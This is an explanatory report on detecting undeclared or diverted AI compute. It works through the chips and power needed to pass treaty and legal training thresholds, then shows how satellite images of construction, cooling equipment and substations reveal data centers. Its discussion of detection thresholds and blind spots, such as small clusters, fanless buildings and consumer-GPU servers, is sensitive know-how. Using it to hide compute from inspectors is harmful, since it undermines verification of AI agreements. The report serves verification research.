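# How Cluster Size Affects the Physical Detection of Diverted AI Compute

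## What diverted compute is and what a searcher looks for

Diverted compute is computing power, in the form of AI chips, that someone has moved to an undeclared place, transferred to an undeclared owner or put to an undeclared use. The declaration might be an export license, a customs form, or a state's report under a treaty. The chips might be in an unreported data center, in a warehouse in the wrong country, or at their declared site, running a job that their owner has not disclosed.

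Governments look for such chips because training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of them, and an export ban or a limit on training does little if enough of the hardware is hidden. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board argues in *Verification of Frontier AI*, but chips are easier to police because they are physical objects that an inspector can count and that need buildings and electricity. How much this helps depends on the number of chips. A few servers fit in a closet, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, the output of a power station.

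### The parts of a cluster

The basic unit of AI compute is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the most common kind. Google uses its own TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Accelerators are used for training (making a model), fine-tuning (adjusting a finished one) and inference (running one for users).

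A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP, so a small cluster can in principle reach the same total as a large one by running for longer. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match their performance. The conversion depends on the numerical precision at which speeds are compared, so two accurate counts of the same cluster can differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares chips at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 performs just under 2 quadrillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed.

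A server is a box that holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Servers sit in metal cabinets called racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and takes up about half a square meter of floor. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it uses more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a data center without AI work commonly uses about 10. Network switches connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model at once.

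All of this equipment together is a cluster. A data center is the facility that houses it, and may hold several clusters. People often use the terms interchangeably, but a searcher outside the fence sees the data center, while most rules concern the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts chips scattered over many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. Developers can also train one model on chips at several sites joined by ordinary network links, which is called distributed training.

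Nearly all the electricity that goes into a rack comes out as heat. In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. The operator usually releases the heat outdoors using either air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration units with rows of fans on top, or water-cooled chillers, which send it to a cooling tower where some of the water evaporates. Both kinds of machinery are large and mostly stand outside, on the roof or beside the building. Some designs lack this outdoor machinery. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside.

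Electricity reaches a large site through a substation, a yard of equipment that lowers the grid's high voltage to a usable level. Some operators also build gas turbines on site, often because the grid connection will take too long. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages.

Epoch AI distinguishes four nested levels of power at a site: the GPUs alone, the servers, all the computing equipment including switches, and the whole facility with its cooling, lighting and losses. The two that matter most to a searcher are IT power, which covers the computing equipment, and facility power, which covers everything. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so a cluster with 10 megawatts of IT power would need a supply of 12 to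 14 megawatts.

Each of these parts can leave a signature, a trace that distinguishes a computing site from other sites. Some signatures are physical, such as a row of chillers, a warm roof, a construction site or a heavy load on the grid. Others are documents, such as a building permit, a customs record or an invoice for several thousand GPUs.

### Three ways for compute to go missing

People use "hidden compute" for three situations that call for different searches. Someone may build and run a data center without declaring it. Chips on their way to a declared data center may disappear through theft, smuggling or a false buyer. Or the chips may arrive and stay at the declared data center but do undeclared work.

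Nuclear inspectors have faced the same division for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, once limited itself largely to the material and facilities that states declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 exposed the weakness of that approach. For states under its most comprehensive agreements, the IAEA (2014) now aims to detect three things: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. These correspond closely to missing chips, misused servers and secret data centers. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework to work out what an AI agreement would have to verify.

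The comparison fails in one respect, because a forbidden training run doesn't change the GPU it ran on. Undeclared use of a reactor changes the material inside it, which an inspector can sample afterwards. To detect a past training run, an inspector needs some record of it.

Of the three situations, only the undeclared data center reliably changes anything outside a building. It needs a shell, electricity and cooling, which can be detected from outside if it is big enough. One variant, which Baker and colleagues list separately, is an undeclared cluster inside a known data center. This is harder to spot because the building, substation and chillers have an innocent explanation, so the searcher has to notice that there is somewhat more of each than there should be.

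Missing chips in a crate leave almost nothing to see, because they draw no power and give off no heat. The evidence is a discrepancy between what a seller shipped and what a buyer can produce on demand. In theory, the declared site should also draw less power than its paperwork implies, but this rarely helps because power use varies anyway. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If a site declares 10,000 accelerators and houses 9,900, the missing 1% is too small to distinguish from that variation. Once someone plugs the missing chips in, they become an undeclared data center, possibly a very small one.

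Servers that do undeclared work inside a declared site change its exterior least of all. The walls, chillers and grid connection are the same whether the chips run a weather model or a prohibited training job. Electricity readings might help a little. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest converting a site's energy use into a rough count of the operations it performed, though they expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Any other evidence is inside the building, in logs, network traffic and what the staff know.

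Renting is the purest example of undeclared use because no chip moves and the owner does not change. A company that cannot legally buy accelerators rents time on them in another country over the internet. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security acted against this practice with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that rent out significant amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries, including China. The rule relies on paperwork, requiring data centers and exporters to investigate who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns them. A satellite would not help detect these rentals because they create nothing new to photograph.

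### Who searches, and with what access

Wasil and colleagues sort search methods by the permission they need. Some work without the suspected country's consent, some require that country to let inspectors in, and some depend on rules about how manufacturers build chips, such as a rule that a chip must be able to report its location. Four kinds of searcher can each use a different mix of these methods.

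In principle, treaty verifiers would have the most access, since they would hold the declarations and could visit declared sites and ask questions there. No treaty on AI chips exists yet, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) drafts one. It would have officials interview data center operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who service the air conditioning, and take reports from whistleblowers. The nuclear record suggests that checking declared chips will be easier than showing that no others exist. Nuclear Engineering International reported that for 61 states in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, and was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

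Export-control officers can refuse a license, demand documents from an exporter, and attach conditions to a sale, but they have less power once the goods have left the country. Blue Lantern, a US State Department program, checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues propose something similar for AI hardware. Export-control officers also decide where to look hardest. The November 2026 rule, for example, lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher than normal risk of diversion.

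Intelligence services can search without anyone's consent. They have satellites, intercepted communications, informants and sometimes stolen grid data, and may well see more than any published study implies. But third parties have trouble verifying what they find, which Baker and colleagues count as a disadvantage of national intelligence, and an agency that reveals its evidence to convince others may lose the source.

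Independent researchers can use only information that anyone can buy or read. Epoch AI works from news reports, commercial satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is a large share for outsiders, but it is a poor guide to how well they would detect someone hiding compute, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, whose owners often announce them. It also warns that many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

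### Noticing, recognizing and proving

Finding a site can mean three things, and a reader judging a search needs to know which one the searcher achieved. Noticing a site means picking it out as worth a second look. Recognizing it means establishing that it houses an AI cluster. The last and hardest step is proving what the cluster is used for.

Epoch AI used satellite images to find and identify new Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. News reports had said only that they were somewhere in the county. The researchers scanned images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that might be data centers. They compared the buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana, and the match confirmed that they were Amazon data centers. The images could not show who was using the chips inside or for what. Epoch AI says that even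 a perfect analysis of a data center sometimes leaves its users unknown, because the rental agreements between AI companies and cloud companies are often secret. Baker and colleagues describe the step from locating a data center to determining its use as "a large leap".

To tell whether a site is *undeclared*, a searcher has to compare it with a list of declarations, because a photograph can't show this. A treaty verifier would have such a list, but an independent researcher usually does not.

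Noticing and recognizing can each fail in two ways, by missing something real or by raising a false alarm. The same is true of a kitchen smoke alarm. Its hit rate is the share of real fires that set it off, and its false alarm rate is the share of evenings without a fire on which it goes off anyway. Burnt toast is a look-alike, an innocent thing with the same signature as a fire. A burning sofa gives off so much more smoke than toast that the alarm can be set to detect the sofa and ignore the toast. A smouldering cigarette does not give off that much smoke, so an alarm sensitive enough to detect it will also go off for toast.

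Other buildings can look like AI clusters and cause false alarms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same air-cooled chillers as a small data center, and that cryptocurrency mines draw the same steady load day and night. These false alarms are a bigger problem because innocent buildings far outnumber clusters. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings of the right size and ten of them hold undeclared clusters. A very good method, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, would flag nine of the ten along with about 1,000 innocent buildings. Someone would then have to check about a thousand addresses to find nine clusters, and most searchers would have to request access to each one.

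A smaller cluster is harder to find because its signature is weaker and more buildings could contain it. Any given search method has a detection threshold, the cluster size below which the method no longer finds most sites. The searcher therefore needs to know the cluster size at which each trace disappears, and whether that is above or below the size that matters.

The smallest cluster a searcher needs to find depends on the rule being enforced. Baker and colleagues aim to oversee the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and deliberately leave smaller users alone. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's tabulation, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. A method that found every cluster of at least 10,000 chips but none smaller would miss part of the range that concerns Baker and colleagues, and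 nearly all of the range that the draft treaty covers.

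## Sizing the target: what a number of chips can do and how much power it draws

Before choosing a method, a searcher has to decide how small a cluster is still worth finding. The answer depends on what the rule forbids and on how long someone could keep the chips running unnoticed. One formula links the two:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

FLOP per second here means the chip's specified top speed, and utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Utilization stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

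An H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so at 40% utilization it performs about 396 trillion. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 would need about three days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take sixteen chips about 500 years and 10,000 chips about 290 days.

The searcher has to judge how slow a run must be before it stops mattering. A five-year run would tie up the chips for much of their working life and give inspectors five years to find them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, considers even a two-year run "unprecedentedly long" and thinks someone might notice it (*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*).

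MIRI's two-year estimate and the five-year estimate above are for the same job, 10^24 FLOP on sixteen H100s, but they use different assumptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes 50% utilization and the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed, and calls these parameters "realistic but optimistic". The measurements in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) favor the slower estimate. After tuning, the training of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, on 1,024 H100s ran at 368 trillion FLOP per second per chip. That is 37% of the chip's top 16-bit speed, but the training was largely in 8-bit, and it is only 19% of the top 8-bit speed.

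Five years is therefore the better guess for an ordinary team. A searcher may still want to plan for two years, because underestimating the team's engineers could mean arriving after the model is finished. If the team turns out to be ordinary, the searcher will only have looked sooner and for smaller clusters than necessary.

Chip specifications can also throw the calculation off by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the arithmetic, and Epoch AI halves those figures because most training doesn't use it. Chip counts can be ambiguous too, because one GB200 is a "superchip" containing two B200 GPUs. A report of 50,000 GB200s might mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000, though in Epoch AI's experience it usually means 50,000.

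### Limits in law and in proposed treaties

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes how lawmakers increasingly use training compute to identify the most powerful models. This measure is crude because better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model from fewer operations. Its advantage, according to MIRI, is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

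The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is 10^26 FLOP. Both laws allow training above these thresholds but impose duties on the developer, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A developer might hide a run to escape those duties.

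Neither law limits the size of a cluster, so a searcher has to work it out by assuming how long the run lasts and solving the formula for the number of chips. Over a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 80 H100s, 10^25 about 800, and 10^26 about 8,000. A three-month run takes four times as many. The chips need not all be in one building.

Proposed treaties go further and ban some training outright. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical limits. MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require monitoring from 10^22, and set a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set the ban at 10^27 and require licensing or similar regulation from 10^25.

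MIRI admits that it may have set its limit at the wrong level, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and the amount needed for a given ability falls every year. It set the limit slightly below the training compute of two strong open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI also considered that a higher limit would be easier for inspectors to enforce, but decided not to give this much weight. It concedes that clusters of 16 H100s are probably too small to monitor reliably.

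Some of the proposals also limit a cluster's speed, which is more useful to a searcher because it can be converted into a number of chips. Miotti and colleagues would regulate clusters from 10^17 FLOP per second and ban them above 10^19. Aguirre would set these limits at 10^18 and 10^20. At 16-bit precision, the lowest of these limits is about 100 H100s and the highest is about 100,000. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so the same limits would apply to clusters half as large. A treaty therefore has to specify the precision.

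The smallest cluster that inspectors must be able to detect is therefore 17 H100s under MIRI's draft, about 100 under Miotti's proposal and about 1,000 under Aguirre's. The speed limits also determine how much time inspectors would have to catch someone misusing a permitted cluster. At 40% utilization, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues allow would need about eight years to reach their banned total of 10^27 FLOP. The largest that Aguirre allows would reach that total in about 290 days.

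MIRI set its limit at 16 chips partly to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many, though the draft allows for lowering the limit to eight. Its definition of a cluster includes chips in the same place, chips in different places with a fast enough link between them, and any chips networked to work on one job. Under a second limit, even a cluster of slow accelerators must be declared if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is the amount in sixteen H100s. The memory limit matters for jobs much smaller than training a new model.

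### Running and fine-tuning a finished model

Someone who already has a trained model doesn't need to repeat the training. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The minimum hardware depends mostly on memory, because the chips have to hold the weights to run the model.

The leading open-weight models have grown quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real tasks, when its weights were released in November 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), divided in a "mixture of experts" design among many small networks, only a few of which process any one piece of text. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent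 Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). This design reduces arithmetic but not memory, because all the experts must stay loaded. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes.

Published hardware figures for Kimi K3, its predecessor of the same size, give a good idea of what a copy needs. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. A user who posted test results on Moonshot AI's page for the model ran it on sixteen H200s in two servers. H100s have only 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights would fill about twenty of them, which in practice means three eight-chip servers.

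Smaller models need fewer chips. Kimi K2.6 runs on one eight-chip H200 server, according to Moonshot AI's *deploy guidance*. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the minimum for DeepSeek-R1 at one eight-chip H100 server, priced at about $350,000. That paper promotes a rival chip and so may overstate the price of GPUs, but the figure is plausible.

The minimum falls further if the owner lets the model run more slowly and keeps most of the weights in ordinary memory. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) describes running DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 on a single server with two gaming GPUs and 1.15 terabytes of ordinary memory. A physical search is very unlikely to find a machine like this. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis.

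An eight-chip H100 server running DeepSeek-R1 has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, half of MIRI's memory limit, so it could stay undeclared. A cluster that held all of Kimi K3 in accelerator memory would exceed the limit whatever its speed, because the weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes. The server with the gaming GPUs would again be exempt, since its two accelerators have only 64 gigabytes in total.

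Fine-tuning a model takes more hardware than running it but less than training it from scratch, and the amount depends on how many of the parameters are adjusted. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which 24 H100s could perform in under a day. Memory is the bigger obstacle. The usual method of adjusting every parameter needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 terabytes in all, which would fill the memory of roughly 560 H100s. A less demanding method freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, and a few servers beyond those that run the model should be enough for this.

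By the same arithmetic, MIRI's 10^23 limit on further training would allow about 160 billion tokens of fine-tuning on this model. A cluster of 560 H100s could process them in five or six days. A searcher worried about extensive reworking of a published model should therefore look for hundreds of chips, or tens if a lighter adjustment would be dangerous enough.

### Why a service for millions is not small

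The sixteen H200s in the user's test could hold Kimi K3, but they could not serve many people. After loading the weights, they had room for about 309,000 tokens across all active conversations, while the model can in principle handle a million in a single one. With 54 requests running at once, the two servers produced about 147 tokens per second in total, or fewer than three per request.

Each additional user requires more memory and arithmetic, so the number of chips needed grows with traffic. Suppose a service has ten million users and one in a hundred is waiting for an answer at any moment. At 54 simultaneous requests per pair of servers, the operator would need about 30,000 H200s to handle those 100,000 requests. A competent company would certainly need fewer, because the test used chips that the model was not designed for and throughput was still rising when the test ended. On sixteen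 newer chips, vLLM got seven times the speed for a single user even without its main shortcut. If anything like that gain held under heavy traffic, several thousand newer chips might be enough, though they would still require a data center.

Operators of large services also spread a single copy of a model over more chips than it needs. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek ran the answer-writing stage of DeepSeek-V3 on 320 GPUs, although a model of that size fits on eight. Each of the model's 256 experts has its own chip, and the remaining chips hold spare copies of the busiest experts. According to the cloud company Northflank (2026), Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3, several times the minimum that works.

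National traffic is far larger still. China's AI services handled more than 500 trillion tokens a day by November 2026, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). That is nearly 6 billion a second, though smaller models presumably handle much of it.

Large-scale private use is a more realistic worry than a secret AI service for millions of strangers, since the customers would know about the service. An organization that wanted a thousand AI agents writing code around the clock would need about 300 H200s at the rate in the user's test, and fewer with better software. That many chips would need much more space than a closet, but training a leading model in a reasonable time would take far more of them.

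### From chips to watts

Once the searcher has settled on a number of chips, the next step is to work out how big an installation they need. Epoch AI does this with two formulas:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

facility power = IT power × PUE

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the processors, memory and fans in the same box. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, including 0.7 for the chip itself. The factor of 1.14 accounts for the network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers, bringing IT power to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. With a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, facility power is 1.7 to 2.0 kilowatts per chip.

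Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. That works out at about $55,000 per H100. The table applies these figures to five sizes of cluster made of actual H100s. Newer chips provide the same number of H100-equivalents with less power.

| H100s | IT power (heat in the computer rooms) | Facility power (heat from the whole site) | Floor area | Cost | Ordinary site with a similar load |
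|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 kW | 14–16 kW | under 1 m² | $0.3 million | small restaurant |
| 100 | 145 kW | 170–200 kW | 30 m² | $5.5 million | supermarket |
| 1,000 | 1.45 MW | 1.7–2.0 MW | 200 m² | $55 million | large hospital |
| 10,000 | 14.5 MW | 17–20 MW | 2,000 m² | $550 million | paper mill or large university campus |
| 100,000 | 145 MW | 170–200 MW | 20,000 m² | $5.5 billion | aluminum smelter |

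Power and heat are in the same columns because they are nearly equal. The heat that the cooling equipment has to remove is between IT power and facility power, since transformers and lights also warm the building.

The floor areas are rougher than the power figures. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents take up about 2,000 square meters and that 100 fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The areas for 1,000 and 100,000 are the 2,000-square-meter figure scaled in proportion. The floor areas cover the building but not the surrounding land that a large site needs for chillers, generators and a substation.

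The cost of the eight-chip server excludes construction, because someone with a single server can put it in an existing room. Based on Epoch AI's allowance for servers and networks, the server costs $300,000, which is between the $350,000 in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* and the $250,000 implied by MIRI's price for sixteen chips. Epoch AI built its cost model for very large data centers, so the totals for 100 and 1,000 chips could be far off.

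The comparisons in the last column are approximate and cover only the amount of electricity used. A supermarket and a container with 100 H100s use similar amounts over a year, but the supermarket also has customers and a car park, and it is quieter at night.

### Why published power figures differ

Published estimates for 10,000 H100s run from 10 megawatts to about 15, and a reader could easily take this for disagreement about the hardware. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes:

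- The chips alone draw 7 megawatts at full power.
- Complete servers draw up to 12.75. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is close to this level, with about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s and 130 for 100,000, or 12 to 13 per 10,000.
- Adding switches and other computing equipment gives 14.5, the source of the figures near 15.
- Adding cooling and electrical losses gives 17 to 20.

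Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts matches none of these levels. They cite Nvidia's specifications for the server, so they seem to have rounded 12.75 megawatts to the nearest power of ten, which is good enough for their comparison of clusters that differ tenfold in size.

The published figures from 10 to 15 megawatts all exclude cooling. A searcher who checks a suspected site against its grid connection should therefore use 17 to 20 megawatts, because the connection has to supply the whole site, including cooling. An electricity bill reflects average use, which is lower. At the usual 60–80% of capacity, a site with 10,000 H100s might average 10 to 16 megawatts over a year, so a searcher who expected a steady 20 would wrongly conclude that some of the chips were missing.

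The formulas can also be used to estimate how many chips a site can run from its power supply. A site with a 20-megawatt supply has between 14 and 17 megawatts for computing, enough for about 10,000 to 11,500 H100s. With newer chips, it could do much more. In the tests on DeepSeek-V3, each GPU in a GB200 system did the work of almost three H100s, so a searcher who knows a site's power supply but not its type of chip can badly underestimate what the site can do.

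Together, the two calculations give the power a cluster would need to reach each limit within a year. California's 10^26 FLOP would take about 8,000 H100s and a supply of 14 to 16 megawatts, comparable to a factory's. The EU's 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.5 megawatts, comparable to a hospital's supply. Exceeding the limit in MIRI's proposed ban would take about 150 kilowatts, slightly less than a supermarket draws.

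## Searching from above: construction, cooling equipment and heat

A site that draws 20 megawatts of electricity has to remove 20 megawatts of heat, and its cooling equipment is usually large enough to see in satellite images, which can be taken without a country's permission. Epoch AI has written the fullest public account of how to search this way, though its researchers mostly study data centers that nobody is trying to hide.

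### Finding candidates

Epoch AI gets most of its leads on data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases, and turns to satellite images once it knows roughly where to look. Occasionally its researchers find new leads in the images. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

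Free satellite images are good enough for a first look at a county or a city. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites take pictures at a resolution of 10 meters, so each pixel covers a 10-by-10-meter square. A building of 2,000 square meters, about the size that 10,000 H100s need, fills only 20 pixels. An analyst can see that someone has cleared the land or put on a roof, but cannot tell what the building is for.

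Recognizing the machinery takes commercial images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, gives prices for commercial images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Covering 10,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Lebanon, would therefore cost at least $150,000 each time. An intelligence agency could easily afford that, but it would be a large expense for a nonprofit.

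FAS considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings look too generic. The New Albany discoveries suggest that searchers can find them in a small area they already have a reason to study. Searching a whole country would probably take software that scans the images automatically, which FAS describes as "primarily conceptual at present". This is a serious weakness in a search for diverted compute, because the operators would keep the data center secret and a government would need its own leads, such as an informant or unusual electricity records.

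### Recognizing the machinery

Epoch AI looks for three features that, in combination, distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- **Cooling equipment** is recognizable by its fans. Cooling towers are large blocks with a few big fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many small fans, such as the 24-fan units at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.
- **Backup generators** are plain boxes in a neat row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
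- **A substation** is usually a gray yard full of metal frames and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates it may have a building of its own.

Counting the small fans on a chiller takes images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and operators generally put water-cooled chillers indoors, where satellites can't image them. Each feature can also be misread. FAS warns that a substation next to a data center may serve the neighbors, and that a very large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

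Satellite images may clearly show a data center, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers them unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. The amount of cooling equipment can help, because AI racks produce much more heat than ordinary ones. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones where construction began at the same time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts two of them as AI sites and excludes the third because it lacks the cooling that AI work would need. Checking for cooling rules out ordinary data centers better than it rules out cryptocurrency mines, which also use a lot of power in a small space.

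### Dating the construction

The stages of building a large data center follow a predictable order. FAS lists site clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer walls, and then the cooling equipment and substations. The process typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, which is longer than many of the training runs a searcher would want to prevent. A searcher who checked every three months would have several chances to notice the site before any chips were running.

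Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how analysts estimate when a data center began operating. Land clearing at the Nebraska site began in November 2021, and the researchers judged that the first building was operating by April 2024. They inferred the date from how long the building had seemed ready: the roof had been finished for six months, and the outdoor equipment had looked complete for five. They dated the second building in much the same way, then checked a later image to confirm that construction had stopped.

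Epoch AI's researchers had better evidence at Horinger. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave colored smears in the image. The researchers saw such smears over the first building's cooling towers in June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began, and water vapor above some of those towers in March 2026. By then another building also had cooling towers, but there was no vapor above them and a crane was still overhead, so the researchers did not count the building as running at full capacity. They counted it two months later, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

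By August 2026, three Horinger buildings were in operation, with an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e at 8-bit precision. These estimates show that outsiders can follow a large Chinese site closely, but it is unclear whether they could have found this one unaided, because its construction began with an official ceremony. The record also rests on only seven high-resolution images, taken months apart, so a building may have been running for some time before anyone could tell.

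Satellite images can also contradict an owner's claims. In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed soil inside a new perimeter. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But FAS found that the builders had not finished the foundations by April 3, and that the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. FAS concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company also moved its target from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for an initial phase.

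Khazna seems to have exaggerated its progress, whereas a treaty verifier would worry about an owner who understated it. Comparing images with the owner's statements would reveal either. Images taken before the roof goes on also show the inside of the building, and FAS suggests that an analyst might estimate the number of rack rows from the foundations.

### Estimating power from the fans

Once the analysts have identified the cooling equipment, they can estimate how much computing it supports. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat one unit can remove from the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is a short calculation:

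IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead, a number slightly above one, accounts for the heat from lights and power supplies.

One of the Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. Epoch AI checked the estimate against a permit document, which lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry counts three gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", or 4.396 kilowatts of heat, so the listed flow corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 212 megawatts. This is within 1% of the estimate from the photograph.

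The match confirms the estimate of cooling capacity, but converting that capacity into IT power is harder. With an overhead of 1.1, the formula would give about 190 megawatts for this one building. Epoch AI attributes only 79 megawatts of IT power to each of three Omaha buildings, or 237 in total, and does not explain the difference in its summary of the site. Operators install spare cooling for hot days and repairs, but this would be a large amount of spare capacity. A count of cooling towers is therefore a guide to the most IT power a building could support, and a searcher needs other evidence of how much it uses.

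Across all its sites, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, this means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 70 and 140 megawatts. In the two cases where the researchers learned the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where they had only some other reference value, such as a chip count, the model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of it. These results may overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it to fit the reference data. Based on product specifications, estimates could be off by up to a factor of two, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment.

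Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because the building was far too small for that much power, but a mistake that led to a believable estimate would have been harder to notice.

The model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack chips more densely. Until then, it is the clearest known exception to the idea that a big cluster needs big outdoor machinery. A searcher who looked only for fans would miss large sites of this type.

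Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI's six sources on power, including direct reports and its own models, give between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Air-quality permits are often useful because they list the backup generators, although the largest AI data centers increasingly have too little backup power to run at full load.

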